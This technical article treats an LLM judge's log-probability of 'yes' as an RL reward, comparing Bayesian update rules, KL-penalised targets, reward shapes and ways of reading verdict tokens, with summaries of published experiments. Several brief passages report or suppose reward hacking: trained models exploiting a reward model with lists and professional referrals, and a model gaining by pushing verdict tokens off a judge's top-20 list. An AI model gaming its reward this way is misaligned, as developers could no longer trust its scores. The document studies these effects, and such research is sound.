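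Jeffrey's rule takes the new probability of the evidence as its input. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it with Jeffrey's example of a gambler who thinks a horse called Mudrunner runs well on mud. Dark clouds make her more confident, though not certain, that the course will be muddy. She keeps her probabilities that Mudrunner will win if the course is muddy and if it is dry, and averages them, weighting each by her new probability of that condition.

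Virtual evidence instead takes a likelihood, which is how much more probable the observation would be if one possibility were true than if another were. Bayes' rule then combines this with the prior to give the new probabilities. Chan and Darwiche compare the two rules in *On the Revision of Probabilistic Beliefs Using Uncertain Evidence* (2003), and Jacobs quotes their account of the difference. Jeffrey's rule requires the effect of the evidence on a person's beliefs, which depends partly on what they believed before, whereas Pearl's rule, virtual evidence, requires only the strength of the evidence.

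Jeffrey's rule and virtual evidence can give very different results. In Jacobs's medical example, someone reads a test result in the dark and is 80% sure that it is positive. Jeffrey's rule averages the two possible posteriors using those weights, 0.8 × 15.4% + 0.2 × 0.1%, and gives a 12% chance of disease. Virtual evidence treats the reading as four times as likely after a positive result as after a negative one. Positive results are rare to begin with, so the chance of disease is only 3%.

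Suppose a damaged log leaves a developer unsure whether the judge's verdict on an output was "yes". Jeffrey's rule applies if the developer is 90% sure it was "yes" after considering everything, including how often the judge accepts outputs. Virtual evidence applies if the marks in the log are nine times as likely after a "yes" as after a "no".

| Update | A | B | C | Probability that the verdict was "yes" |
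|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Jeffrey's rule, new probability 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| Virtual evidence, ratio 9 to 1 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.79 |
| Certain "yes" | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

*Pearl's and Jeffrey's Update as Modes of Learning in Probabilistic Programming* (Jacobs and Stein, 2023) describes the rules as different sampling programs. For the damaged log, both can be variants of rejection sampling. A program for virtual evidence draws an output and a verdict, keeps the output with probability 0.9 if the verdict is "yes" or 0.1 if it is "no", and otherwise starts again. A program for Jeffrey's rule first picks a verdict, "yes" with probability 0.9, and then draws outputs until the judge returns that verdict.

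The log-probability reward with β = 1 applies virtual evidence to the output. It multiplies each answer's prior probability by the likelihood of a "yes" for that answer, and these likelihoods are in the ratio 0.1 to 0.5 to 0.9. The verdict probabilities add up to 1.5, so they can't be the new probabilities that Jeffrey's rule needs for the three answers. They also don't include how often the base model writes each answer, so multiplying by π0 counts the prior only once. For the verdict itself, the update is ordinary conditioning, the special case of Jeffrey's rule in which the probability of "yes" rises to 1.

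A developer who wanted Jeffrey's rule with a new probability q below 1 would need a different reward:

r = log [q p(yes | x, y) / Z + (1 − q)(1 − p(yes | x, y)) / (1 − Z)].

This reward mixes the "yes" and "no" posteriors, and it depends on the acceptance rate Z, so the developer would have to estimate Z for every prompt. When q = 0.3, the acceptance rate in the running example, the reward is zero for every output, so training doesn't change the base model. Jacobs notes that an update by Jeffrey's rule changes nothing when the new probability is the one already predicted, and an update on virtual evidence changes nothing when the likelihood is the same for every possibility. A judge that always reports the base rate is an example of the second case.

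Munk and colleagues point out that each rule can reproduce the other's result with suitably chosen inputs. In the table, Jeffrey's rule with a new probability of 0.79 would match the virtual-evidence row. They consider this equivalence purely computational, because the inputs still mean different things. Jeffrey's rule also assumes that the news changes the probability of the verdict without changing how likely each output is given each verdict. If the developer learned instead that the judge favours confident prose, those likelihoods would need revision, and changing q wouldn't revise them. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a similar objection from Jonathan Weisberg. After a glance at a red-looking jelly bean, learning that the lighting is tricky should lower one's confidence that the bean is red, but Jeffrey's rule applied to its colour alone can't account for this.

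### Combining verdicts

Developers sometimes use several judges and add their log-probability rewards. Adding the rewards multiplies the likelihoods, so the order of the judges doesn't matter. But Jacobs observes that repeated updates by Jeffrey's rule can depend on their order. *Getting Wiser from Multiple Data* (2024) attributes the difference between the rules for several pieces of evidence to whether each rule assumes independence.

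Wang and colleagues use such a sum to align a model to be both helpful and harmless. The sum is the log-probability that a response has both properties, if the two judgments are independent given the prompt and response. A response with a 0.9 chance of each has a 0.81 chance of both, while one with chances of 0.45 and 0.99 has about a 0.45 chance of both, so the sum favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8.

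On the verdict reading, two judges run separately on the same finished output are independent, so the probability that both say "yes" is the product of their verdict probabilities. On the credence reading, multiplying can count the same evidence twice. Suppose two copies of one judge each give B a probability of 0.5 because neither can check a crucial step. The chance of two "yes" verdicts is 0.25, but the second copy adds no information, so the credence that B is acceptable should stay at 0.5. Adding the two rewards gives the same target as two successive rounds of training with one judge, which put C ahead of B in the earlier example. That target is the correct posterior given two "yes" verdicts, but it overstates the evidence if it is read as an update about acceptability.

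## How the KL coefficient and the form of the reward change the target

Two copies of one judge double every reward. Halving β has the same effect on the target, which depends only on the ratio r/β. With the log-probability reward, exp(r/β) equals p(yes | x, y)^(1/β), so training aims at

π*(y | x) = π0(y | x) p(yes | x, y)^(1/β) / Z,

where Z is again the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is tempered conditioning, or Bayes' rule with the likelihood raised to a power. Wang and colleagues build the exponent into their goal from the start, as a setting for how strongly to favour good responses. For any reward, *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* describes the optimum as a Gibbs posterior, which comes from a generalised Bayes' rule that allows exp(r/β) in place of a true likelihood.

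### Repeated verdicts and fractions of a verdict

The table below shows how the target changes with β in the running example. The last column gives the chance that the judge accepts an output drawn from the target.

| β | Likelihood | A | B | C | KL from base | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | p^0.1 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.004 | 32% |
| 2 | p^0.5 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 42% |
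| 1 | p | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 54% |
| 0.5 | p² | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 69% |
| 0.1 | p^10 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 2.2 | 90% |

When 1/β is a whole number, the target is the ordinary posterior given 1/β independent "yes" verdicts. For β = 0.5, a rejection sampler would ask the judge twice about each output and keep only the outputs that got "yes" both times. It would need 6.2 draws per kept output, compared with 3.3 for a single verdict.

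At β = 2, the target is still a posterior, but for a more lenient judge who accepts A, B and C with probabilities 0.32, 0.71 and 0.95 (the square roots of the originals). It doesn't correspond to conditioning on any whole number of the original judge's verdicts. Multiplying the verdict probabilities by a constant leaves the target unchanged at every β, as it did at β = 1, but raising them to a power changes the target because it changes the ratios between outputs.

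Lowering β in tempered conditioning sharpens only the judge's contribution and leaves π0 unchanged, whereas lowering the sampling temperature makes a model favour its own most probable words. Squaring the base probabilities instead would give 78% A, 20% B and 2% C, favouring A, the answer the judge rates lowest.

The target approaches the base model as β grows, and concentrates on the outputs with the highest verdict probability as β shrinks towards zero. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that some recent methods drop the KL penalty to allow larger shifts.

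### When sharpening helps

Sharpening means choosing a β below 1. Whether it removes bad outputs depends on where the judge's errors come from. For the earlier prompt, where 1% of the base model's outputs are good, three judges give targets with the same share of good outputs at β = 1 but very different shares at other values of β.

| Judge | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = ⅓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
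| 0.9 for every good output, 0.05 for every bad one | 4% | 15% | 77% | 98% |
| Certain "yes" for 90% of good and 5% of bad outputs, certain "no" for the rest | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 0.9 for good and for polished wrong outputs, about 0.014 for plainly bad ones | 6% | 15% | 20% | 20% |

The judge in the top row scores every good output above every bad one, so bad outputs get through only because a single verdict is random. Each "yes" multiplies the odds of good to bad by 0.9/0.05 = 18. The odds start at 1 to 99 and rise to 18 to 99 after one "yes" and 324 to 99 after two.

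Sharpening has no effect in the middle row, because the judge would give the same verdict each time the developer asked, and its scores of 0 and 1 stay the same at any power. In the bottom row, sharpening removes the plainly bad outputs, but polished wrong answers still outnumber good ones by four to one, so their share of the target rises from 62% to 80%. Sharpening only uses information already in the scores, so it can't correct a wrong score.

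Lowering β can also magnify an error. If A were the only acceptable answer in the running example, its share would fall from 20% at β = 1 to 4% at β = 0.5.

For a calibrated judge and a single prompt, sharpening never lowers the share of good outputs. If the judge in the running example is calibrated, the "Accepted" column above also gives the share of good outputs, which rises with each row. But sharpening also makes the good answers less varied. C supplies 30% of the base model's good answers but two-thirds of the good answers in the target at β = 0.5. A developer who wants good answers in the base model's proportions has a reason to stay at β = 1, while one who cares only about the failure rate has a reason to go lower.

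### Raw probabilities, log-odds and hard verdicts

A developer could compute the reward from the same verdict probability in other ways. The table keeps β at 1 and changes only the reward. "Weight" is the factor exp(r) that multiplies the base probability before renormalisation. For the hard verdicts, an output passes if its verdict probability is at least 0.5.

| Reward | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
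| Raw probability, p | e^p | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Hard verdict scored 1 or 0 | e or 1 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Log-probability, log p | p | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Hard verdict scored 0 or −∞ | 1 or 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)) | p / (1 − p) | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.71 |

Using the raw probability as the reward filters outputs only weakly. Training raises the probability of an output the judge is certain to accept by at most a factor of e (about 2.7) relative to one it is certain to reject. Developers can end up with this target unintentionally if they sample a verdict each time and give a reward of 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", because the average reward for an output is then p, the raw probability.

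Scoring a hard verdict 0 for a pass and −∞ for a fail gives the same target as the earlier verifier that passed only B and C. It ignores how much higher the judge's probability is for C than for B, and the result depends heavily on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.51, B would fail and C would get all the probability. Scoring the same verdicts 1 and 0 leaves some probability on outputs that fail, but very little when β is small. At β = 0.1, a pass multiplies an output's weight by e^10, or about 22,000, relative to a fail.

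The log-odds are the log-probability of "yes" minus the log-probability of "no". Their weight, p/(1 − p), is the average number of "yes" verdicts an output would get if a developer asked the judge about it repeatedly until the judge said "no". This is 0.11 for A, 1 for B and 9 for C. If the developer did this for 1,000 draws from the base model and kept one copy of an output for each "yes", the result would be about 67 copies of A, 300 of B and 900 of C, which are the proportions in the table. An output that never got a "no" would gain copies without limit and outnumber all the others.

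Wang and colleagues compare two responses that beat a reference response with probabilities 0.99 and 0.999. At β = 1, training on log-odds multiplies the probability of the better response relative to the other by about 10, while training on log-probabilities multiplies it by about 1.01. They doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell such responses apart, so training on log-odds would produce large shifts in the model's probabilities from noise in the reward.

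| Change in verdict probability | Raw probability | Log-probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.01 | × 1.01 | × 10 | × 10.1 |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | × 1.11 | × 1.22 | × 1.49 |
| 0.99 to 0.999 | × 1.01 | × 1.01 | × 10.1 |

The log-probability behaves like the log-odds when the judge almost surely rejects an output and like the raw probability when it almost surely accepts one. Its diminishing returns near 1 limit the effect of noise among excellent outputs, but a small β weakens this protection. Raising the probability of acceptance from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies an output's relative weight in the target by 1.57 at β = 0.02 and by about 8,500 at β = 0.001.

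### Acceptance for a given amount of drift

Comparing rewards at the same β is a little unfair, since each form moves the model a different distance. The log-odds reward at β = 2 has a target of 25% A, 37.5% B and 37.5% C, and the raw-probability reward has the same target at a β of about 0.36. This shared target's KL divergence from the base model is 0.36, almost the same as that of the log-probability target at β = 1, which is 20% A, 50% B and 30% C. At nearly equal KL divergence, the log-probability reward takes more from A and gives more to B, while the other two put more on C, the top-scoring answer.

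The judge would accept 55% of outputs from the raw-probability target and 54% from the log-probability one. The raw-probability target must have the higher rate, because maximising expected p minus a KL penalty gives the highest acceptance rate possible at the resulting KL divergence from the base model. Rewarding p is therefore the better choice for a developer who wants a high pass rate while staying near the base model. A developer might instead reward log p to obtain the posterior, or because they trust small differences near the top of p's range less than large ones near the bottom.

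Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, found that best-of-n sampling beats the base model almost as often as any method can at the same KL divergence. In best-of-n sampling, a developer draws n responses from the base model, ranks them by reward and returns the best. Let Q be the probability that a response beats a random response from the base model. If there are no ties, best-of-n multiplies the base probability of a response by nQ^(n − 1). This is equivalent to conditioning on n − 1 independent verdicts of "better than a base sample", or to using a log-probability reward with β = 1/(n − 1), so choosing the log-probability form sacrifices almost nothing in this case.

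Best-of-4 wins against the base model 80% of the time, at a KL divergence of 0.64. The policy with the highest win rate for a given KL divergence uses exp(cQ), where Q is a response's rank among the base model's responses, scaled from 0 to 1. This is the raw-probability form, with the constant c set by the permitted KL divergence. Gui and colleagues calculate that its win rate is less than one percentage point higher than best-of-n's, and that the gap is largest at n = 2. This comparison relies on the base model's values of Q being spread evenly between 0 and 1. A judge's verdict probabilities may cluster anywhere in that range, so the two forms may not perform as similarly when applied to them.

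### Adding verdicts on several criteria

Adding the log-probability rewards for several criteria conditions the base model on "yes" to all of them, if the verdicts are independent given the prompt and the output. The verdicts can still be correlated across outputs. For example, helpful answers may tend to be more harmful, as long as the judgments of helpfulness and harmfulness on any one answer don't influence each other.

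Summing other forms of the reward across criteria is not equivalent to conditioning on a "yes" to every criterion. Under summed log-odds, Wang and colleagues' balanced response, with a 0.9 chance of passing each of two tests, ties exactly with one whose chances are 0.45 and 0.99. The problem gets worse with more criteria. An answer with a 0.99 chance on nine criteria and 0.1 on the tenth scores higher than an answer with a 0.9 chance on all ten.

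| Summed reward | Weight of the even answer relative to the lopsided one |
|---|---|
| Log-probability | 3.8 |
| Raw probability | 0.99 |
| Log-odds | about 1 / 29,000,000 |

Summed log-odds heavily favour the answer that will probably fail a test, because nine near-certain passes outweigh the failure. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) objects to weighted sums of raw rewards on the same grounds. Many slightly positive scores can hide a critically low one, and training keeps raising scores that are already more than adequate.

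Weighting the criteria doesn't restore the Bayesian interpretation. A weight w on a criterion raises its verdict probability to the power w, so a weight of 2 is equivalent to requiring two independent "yes" verdicts on that criterion. Averaging the log-probabilities of n criteria instead of adding them has the same effect as multiplying the KL coefficient β by n. Wang and colleagues avoid weights and instead adjust the threshold that a response must meet on each criterion.

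The independence assumption matters more. The chance of meeting each criterion doesn't determine the chance of meeting both. If each chance is 0.9, the joint chance lies between 0.8 and 0.9, so the product, 0.81, is off by at most 0.09. If each is 0.5, the joint chance can be anything from 0 to 0.5, while the product is always 0.25. The sum of log-probabilities can therefore be badly wrong for borderline outputs, too low when the criteria overlap and too high when they conflict.

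Overlap is the more likely problem when developers add several judges' log-probabilities to get a more reliable verdict on one question. Judges with similar training may share blind spots, which the sum counts more than once. With n identical judges, using the sum is equivalent to tempered conditioning on one judge's verdict with β divided by n. Averaging corrects this exactly only when the judges are identical. For partly correlated judges, the right correction is between summing and averaging, and developers need data on how often the judges' errors coincide to work it out.

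If training is read as conditioning on the judge's verdicts, having a single judge answer the questions one after another removes the need to assume that the answers are independent. By the product rule, the log-probability of "yes" to the first question plus the log-probability of "yes" to the second, given "yes" to the first, equals the log-probability of "yes" to both.

### Wang and colleagues' experiments

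In 2024, Wang and colleagues published the most direct test of the log-probability form, using trained reward models instead of prompted judges. They learned the rewards from pairs of responses with the Bradley–Terry model. In this model, the probability that people prefer the first response to the second is σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the responses' rewards and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) converts log-odds into a probability.

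Only differences between rewards matter in this model, because adding the same amount to all the rewards for one prompt leaves every preference unchanged. A reference response fixes the zero point, and the training reward is the log-probability of beating that response, log σ(r − r_ref). The raw reward equals the log-odds of beating the reference plus a constant for each prompt, so training on it instead aims at the log-odds target.

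The model in training was the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2, first fine-tuned on the preferred responses in a public dataset of conversations about helpfulness. The reward models were much smaller, with 220 million parameters. The data were Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, with 44,000 and 42,000 examples respectively, and each training set was split between reward modelling and reinforcement learning. Training ran for 20,000 steps at each of several KL coefficients, eight per reward for helpfulness and six for harmlessness, to compare the two rewards at different amounts of drift from the starting model.

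The reference for helpfulness was the 85th percentile already described, and for harmlessness it was a canned refusal such as "I can't answer that". Two models evaluated the results. The first was the larger reward model kept out of training. Under this model, a response won if it scored above the 85th percentile of the starting model's responses for helpfulness, or the 95th for harmlessness. The second was a prompted PaLM 2 model that compared responses in both orders, with eight samples per order and a majority vote.

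The log-probability reward gave higher win rates on both tasks, with both evaluators, at every level of drift. Wang and colleagues also compared models with similar KL divergence and found that the log-probability reward led to fewer responses with very low or very high rewards. Very high rewards often come from exploiting the reward model. Models trained on raw rewards increasingly formatted answers as lists or told users to consult a professional, and the log-probability reward substantially reduced both behaviors. Wang and colleagues counted referrals crudely, by searching for words such as "therapist", "lawyer" and "police", but they used the same search for all the models.

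Summing the log-probability rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness worked better than the best of several weighted sums of the raw rewards. More of the resulting responses beat the starting model's median on both properties, and their scores were more balanced.

They repeated this test with best-of-k sampling, up to k = 191, which involves no reinforcement learning. Applying an increasing transformation to a single reward doesn't change which response scores best, so the gain in best-of-k sampling must come from how the two rewards combine. In reinforcement learning, the advantage was largest at high drift, where the raw-reward models had deteriorated.

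The ablation, which removed one part of the method at a time, shows that the reference matters. Subtracting the reference without applying the log-sigmoid did not change performance, as the theory predicts, because a constant cancels. Applying the log-sigmoid with the reference fixed at zero did worse than using the raw reward. Changing the reference in the running example shows why.

| Reference | Verdict probabilities | Target at β = 1 |
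|---|---|---|
| More lenient (odds × 9) | 0.50, 0.90, 0.99 | 0.45, 0.40, 0.15 |
| Original | 0.10, 0.50, 0.90 | 0.20, 0.50, 0.30 |
| Stricter (odds ÷ 9) | 0.01, 0.10, 0.50 | 0.08, 0.34, 0.57 |

If the bar is very low, everything passes and the target stays close to the base model. As the bar becomes very high, all the probabilities become small, p becomes nearly equal to p/(1 − p), and the target approaches the one a log-odds reward would give. For a prompted judge, the standard in the question serves as the reference. A judge that accepts nearly everything would leave the model little to learn from, no matter how well it ranked the outputs.

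These experiments are better evidence for the shape of the reward than for conditioning on one verdict. The KL coefficients for the log-probability reward on helpfulness ran from about 0.02 to 0.14, which gives exponents between 7 and 49. Training therefore aimed at the equivalent of at least seven "yes" verdicts. The experiments also do not show how a prompted judge's probabilities would behave, because the reward model here was trained on comparisons and so has at least learned its log-odds from preference data.

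### Later evidence on the shape of the reward

Later work on similar problems doesn't always use the logarithm. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) also subtracts a reference reward, but it rewards the preference probability itself, a sigmoid of the reward difference, averaged over several reference responses. The paper argues that the sigmoid makes training more stable because it has an upper limit and is steepest where a response scores the same as the reference. Both forms level off for excellent responses, but for terrible ones the log-probability keeps falling while the raw probability is flat.

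In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) experimented on the same helpfulness and harmlessness data with a larger PaLM 2 model. They ranked each response against 100 responses from the base model and used its rank, a number between 0 and 1, as the reward. This gave a better trade-off between win rate and drift than two methods that train a model to imitate best-of-n, whose ideal target uses the logarithm of the rank. On a summarisation task, the methods performed about equally. These results don't isolate the effect of the logarithm, because the InfAlign method also beat an existing method with the same ideal target, so at least some of the gain came from the training procedure.

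Balashankar and colleagues' more useful finding is that the best shape for the reward depends on how people will use the model. If users draw four responses and keep the best, the model should take more risks, and a reward that climbs steeply near the top does better than either p or log p. If an attacker draws four and keeps the worst, the lower end matters most. In their calculations for this case, the logarithm does better than the raw rank, and a reward even steeper at the bottom does better than both. In training, rewards matched to the use raised win rates by up to 3% on helpfulness and 8% on summaries when the best of several responses was kept, and by up to 5% on harmlessness when the worst was kept.

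### Reference answers instead of verdicts

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* compares probability and log-probability rewards computed on a known reference answer instead of a judge's "yes". The experiments used two 3-billion-parameter models, one from the Llama family and one from Qwen. The results below are for the MATH benchmark. Accuracy is the percentage of exact matches, either when the model always picks its most likely next word or when it samples. Perplexity is higher when the model assigns lower probability to the correct answers, so lower is better.

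| Model and reward | Accuracy, likeliest word | Accuracy, sampled | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, correct or not | 42.7 | 41.4 | 13.9 |
| Llama, probability | 44.2 | 41.4 | 7.1 |
| Llama, log-probability | 43.3 | 34.7 | 2.2 |
| Qwen, correct or not | 55.9 | 55.4 | 8.3 |
| Qwen, probability | 56.5 | 53.3 | 5.9 |
| Qwen, log-probability | 56.8 | 44.2 | 1.6 |

Models trained with the log-probability reward and the correct-or-not reward score nearly the same when they answer with their most likely word. When they sample their answers, the model trained with the log-probability reward scores 7 to 11 points lower. The logarithm penalizes confident errors severely, so that model keeps some probability on every plausible answer, and sampling sometimes picks a wrong one.

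The ranking changed when the reference was a whole proof. The chance of reproducing a long text exactly is so close to zero that the raw probability gave almost no signal, and the two models' perplexities stayed at their starting values of 3.62 and 3.27. The log-probability reward lowered them to 3.04 and 2.77, which only matched ordinary fine-tuning on the proofs. The reasoning also nearly disappeared, shrinking from 474 tokens to 9 for Llama. A stronger KL penalty preserved the reasoning but worsened the results.

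The logarithm's advantage at very low probabilities should carry over to verdicts. If the judge gives every sampled draft a probability below 0.001, the raw probabilities barely differ, but the logarithm still rewards a tenfold improvement. The drawback carries over too, because a tenfold difference between two very poor drafts may be noise in the judge. Such low values should be less common for verdicts, though, because a "yes" is one short word, while a proof's probability is the product of hundreds of token probabilities.

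The conditioning result doesn't apply here because it depends on a judge that stays fixed during training. Here the model being trained computes its own reward, so the likelihood changes during training. The KL coefficient was 0.001 on the mathematics benchmarks with short answers and zero in the main experiments with long answers. Even if the likelihood were fixed, a coefficient of 0.001 would raise it to the power of 1,000. *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration* (2026) adds that after long reasoning, such rewards can vary very little between attempts, which gives training little to learn from.

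### The log-probability of "True" without a KL penalty

*TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026), a robotics method, comes closer to using a judge's verdict as the reward. It gives a vision-language model a video of a robot and a statement that the robot completes a given task. The reward is the log-probability that the next word is "True". The model needs no training as a judge. On 150 successful recordings, the average reward was −1.68 with the correct task description and −5.04 with a wrong one, so the typical probability of "True" was about 29 times higher for the correct task.

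Chen and colleagues score each recording at successive points and use the changes in score to weight examples for imitation. A step that raises the probability of "True" from p₁ to p₂ gets the weight (p₂/p₁)^0.2, capped at 2, which it reaches only if the probability rises at least 32-fold in one step. A step that lowers the probability gets a weight below 1 but above 0, so the model still learns from it, but less. This weighting has the form of tempered conditioning, and its exponent corresponds to β = 5.

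The training objective has no KL term. The robot's controller learns to imitate human demonstrations, some of which count more than others. The ideal result is therefore the distribution of demonstrations reweighted by the judge, so the demonstrations replace the base model as the prior. Training starts from the pretrained controller, but nothing in the objective keeps the result close to it.

With 50 demonstrations per task, the weighted version beat plain imitation on all six tasks. The score out of ten trials, with credit for partial completion, rose from 7 to 10 on two tasks and from 5.67 to 6.33 on the task with the smallest gain. With ten trials per task, some of these gains could be due to chance. The results suggest that the log-probability of a verdict is a useful training signal, but the experiment didn't test whether a KL-penalised model reaches the base model's posterior.

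## How a verdict probability is read from a judge model

The derivation takes p(yes | x, y) as given, but a developer has to compute it from the judge's next-token probabilities. Developers can do this in several ways, which can lead to different targets.

### From prompt to probability

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Put the user's prompt, the output and the question about it into the judge's prompt.
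2. End that prompt exactly where the judge's answer would begin.
3. Run the judge once and take its probabilities for the next token.
4. Add up the probabilities of all the tokens that spell "yes", and do the same for "no".
5. Use the total for "yes" as it stands, or divide it by the sum of the two totals.

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ask a judge whether a response meets one criterion. They read the log-probabilities of "Yes" and "No", using a single spelling of each, then subtract the log-probability of "No" from that of "Yes" and apply the sigmoid function, which gives P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)).

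The fourth step is needed because a judge's vocabulary usually has separate tokens for "yes", "Yes" and "YES", and for the same words with a space in front. Suppose the judge gives these three spellings probabilities of 0.15, 0.30 and 0.05. The pooled probability is 0.50, but a developer who counted only "Yes" would get 0.30, which is 0.6 times the pooled value. This factor cancels if it is the same for every output to the prompt. But if the judge's choice of spelling varies with the output, training favours outputs that lead the judge to answer "Yes" rather than "yes" or "YES".

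Pooling can also include too many tokens. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, found that 765 tokens in the vocabulary of Gemma 3, a Google model, match a simple rule for words beginning with "no", including "not" and "November". In their tests, switching to exact matching changed the scores' ranking accuracy by at most 0.0011, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

When a verdict takes more than one token, its log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. *Beyond Answer Voting* (2026) uses this sum to score each of its judge's five labels, such as "LEFT_CORRECT", then normalises across the five. The paper doesn't divide the sum by the number of tokens. This suits conditioning, because a per-token average isn't the log-probability of any event.

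### Answers that are neither "yes" nor "no"

A judge may begin with "The" or "Let" instead of a verdict. Let a be the probability that its first token is some form of "yes" or "no", so that a = P(yes) + P(no). Then

log P(yes) = log [P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))] + log a.

The raw reward on the left equals the normalised reward plus a bonus for outputs that make the judge more likely to open with a verdict. Training on the raw reward conditions the base model on the judge opening with "yes", while the normalised reward conditions it on "yes" given that the judge opens with a verdict.

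In the running example, suppose the judge always gives its verdict on A and B immediately, but C is technical, and there the judge starts with some other remark 60% of the time.

| Output | P(yes) | P(no) | Other | Normalised | Target, raw | Target, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

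The raw form ranks B above C, and the normalised form reverses that order. A rejection sampler for the raw target would discard C whenever the judge began with a remark, whereas a sampler for the normalised target would resample the judge's reply until it began with "yes" or "no".

Normalising is safe when a is close to 1. When a is tiny, the result depends on tokens that the judge would almost never have produced. A judge that gives 0.0009 to "yes" and 0.0001 to "no" also has a normalised probability of 0.9. Training could then drift towards outputs that make the judge unlikely to give either answer but leave "yes" more likely than "no". The raw reward for such an output would be −7.0, which discourages this drift, but the raw form also penalises good outputs that prompt the judge to comment. The log-odds reward is the same with or without normalising, since a cancels. Logging a for each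 output takes no extra computation and shows whether the choice matters.

### What an interface returns

Commercial services that return log-probabilities typically give only those of the 20 or so most likely tokens. Gulati and Wunder measured the effect of this limit by having three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters solve problems from two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, and then judge their own answers. Keeping only the top 20 tokens changed the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, by less than 0.0001. Both verdicts were missing from the top 20 for at most 7 of 4,883 answers, and Gulati and Wunder gave those answers a score of 0.5.

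Missing tokens are a bigger problem when the reward is a logarithm than when the probabilities are used only for ranking. If "yes" is missing from the judge's list of most probable tokens, its computed probability is zero and the reward is minus infinity. A developer can instead use the probability of the last listed token, which is an upper bound for any missing token. Filling in 0.5 when both "yes" and "no" are missing is riskier in training. It gives a reward of −0.693, much better than the −2.303 for a rejection with a "yes" probability of 0.1, so the model being trained could gain by pushing both words off the list.

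Even with these limits, the probability preserves much more information than the verdict alone. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K, the AUROC was 0.873 with the probability and 0.582 with only the yes-or-no verdict.

Newer interfaces don't show how the score is calculated. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested "decision models", which providers offer specifically for answering typed questions. For a yes-or-no question, these models return one score between 0 and 1, so the user can't see how much probability went to other tokens. Liu and colleagues also put the same questions to ordinary language models, either normalising the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" or asking the model to write down a probability. A written "0.8" is a statement about the output, not the probability that the judge will say "yes", so training on it relies on the credence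 reading alone.

### Judges that don't open with a verdict

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, measured how often a judge's first token is something other than a verdict. They showed five small judges pairs of responses, asked which was better, and told them to answer with exactly one character. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. The researchers obtained a verdict in two ways. For the forced reading, they took whichever of the two verdict tokens had the higher probability at the first position, even if the judge would have written something else. For the generated reading, they let the judge write up to 500 tokens, or 1,500 on a second attempt, and extracted its conclusion.

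On JudgeBench, a set of 620 mostly technical comparisons, the three Qwen3 judges failed to open with a verdict in at least one order on 12%, 34% and 49% of pairs. The largest, with 8 billion parameters, had the highest rate. Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini failed to do so on under 3% of pairs.

When a judge hadn't opened with a verdict, the forced reading mostly reflected the order of the responses. Across 924 such pairs, swapping the responses reversed the forced verdict 89.7% of the time and the generated verdict 47.5% of the time. In 827 of the 829 forced-verdict reversals, the judge picked the first response in both orders.

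Small changes in format had large effects. Asking the 8-billion-parameter judge to answer "1" or "2" instead of "X" or "Y" raised the share of pairs with an immediate verdict from 51% to 68%. On LLMBar, a benchmark of short instruction-following tasks, the same judge always gave an immediate verdict. Constrained decoding, which blocks every token except the allowed answers, doesn't help because it gives the same result as the forced reading.

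A judge can also open with one verdict and then switch to another. Villuri and colleagues found this in 0 to 5.5% of the pairs they checked, depending on the judge. Typically the judge wrote "X" and then gave reasoning that concluded Y.

The forced reading did little harm to accuracy, which moved by less than one point in seven of ten conditions, partly because the judges were already close to guessing on the affected pairs. The evidence on reversals comes only from Qwen3 models, because the other judges produced too few cases to analyse. A judge that sees outputs one at a time can't be biased by their order within a pair, but it could have a similar default. Suppose that its forced reading is 0.7 whenever it would otherwise have started by reasoning. An output that it would accept 10% of the time after reasoning then gets seven times the likelihood it should, only because the output is complicated.

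### Verdicts after written reasoning

Some judges always reason before they answer. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that such models use up a 10-token limit on reasoning without reaching a verdict, so the probability read at the first token is only that of the start of the reasoning. An alternative is to let the judge finish reasoning and read the probability where it gives its verdict.

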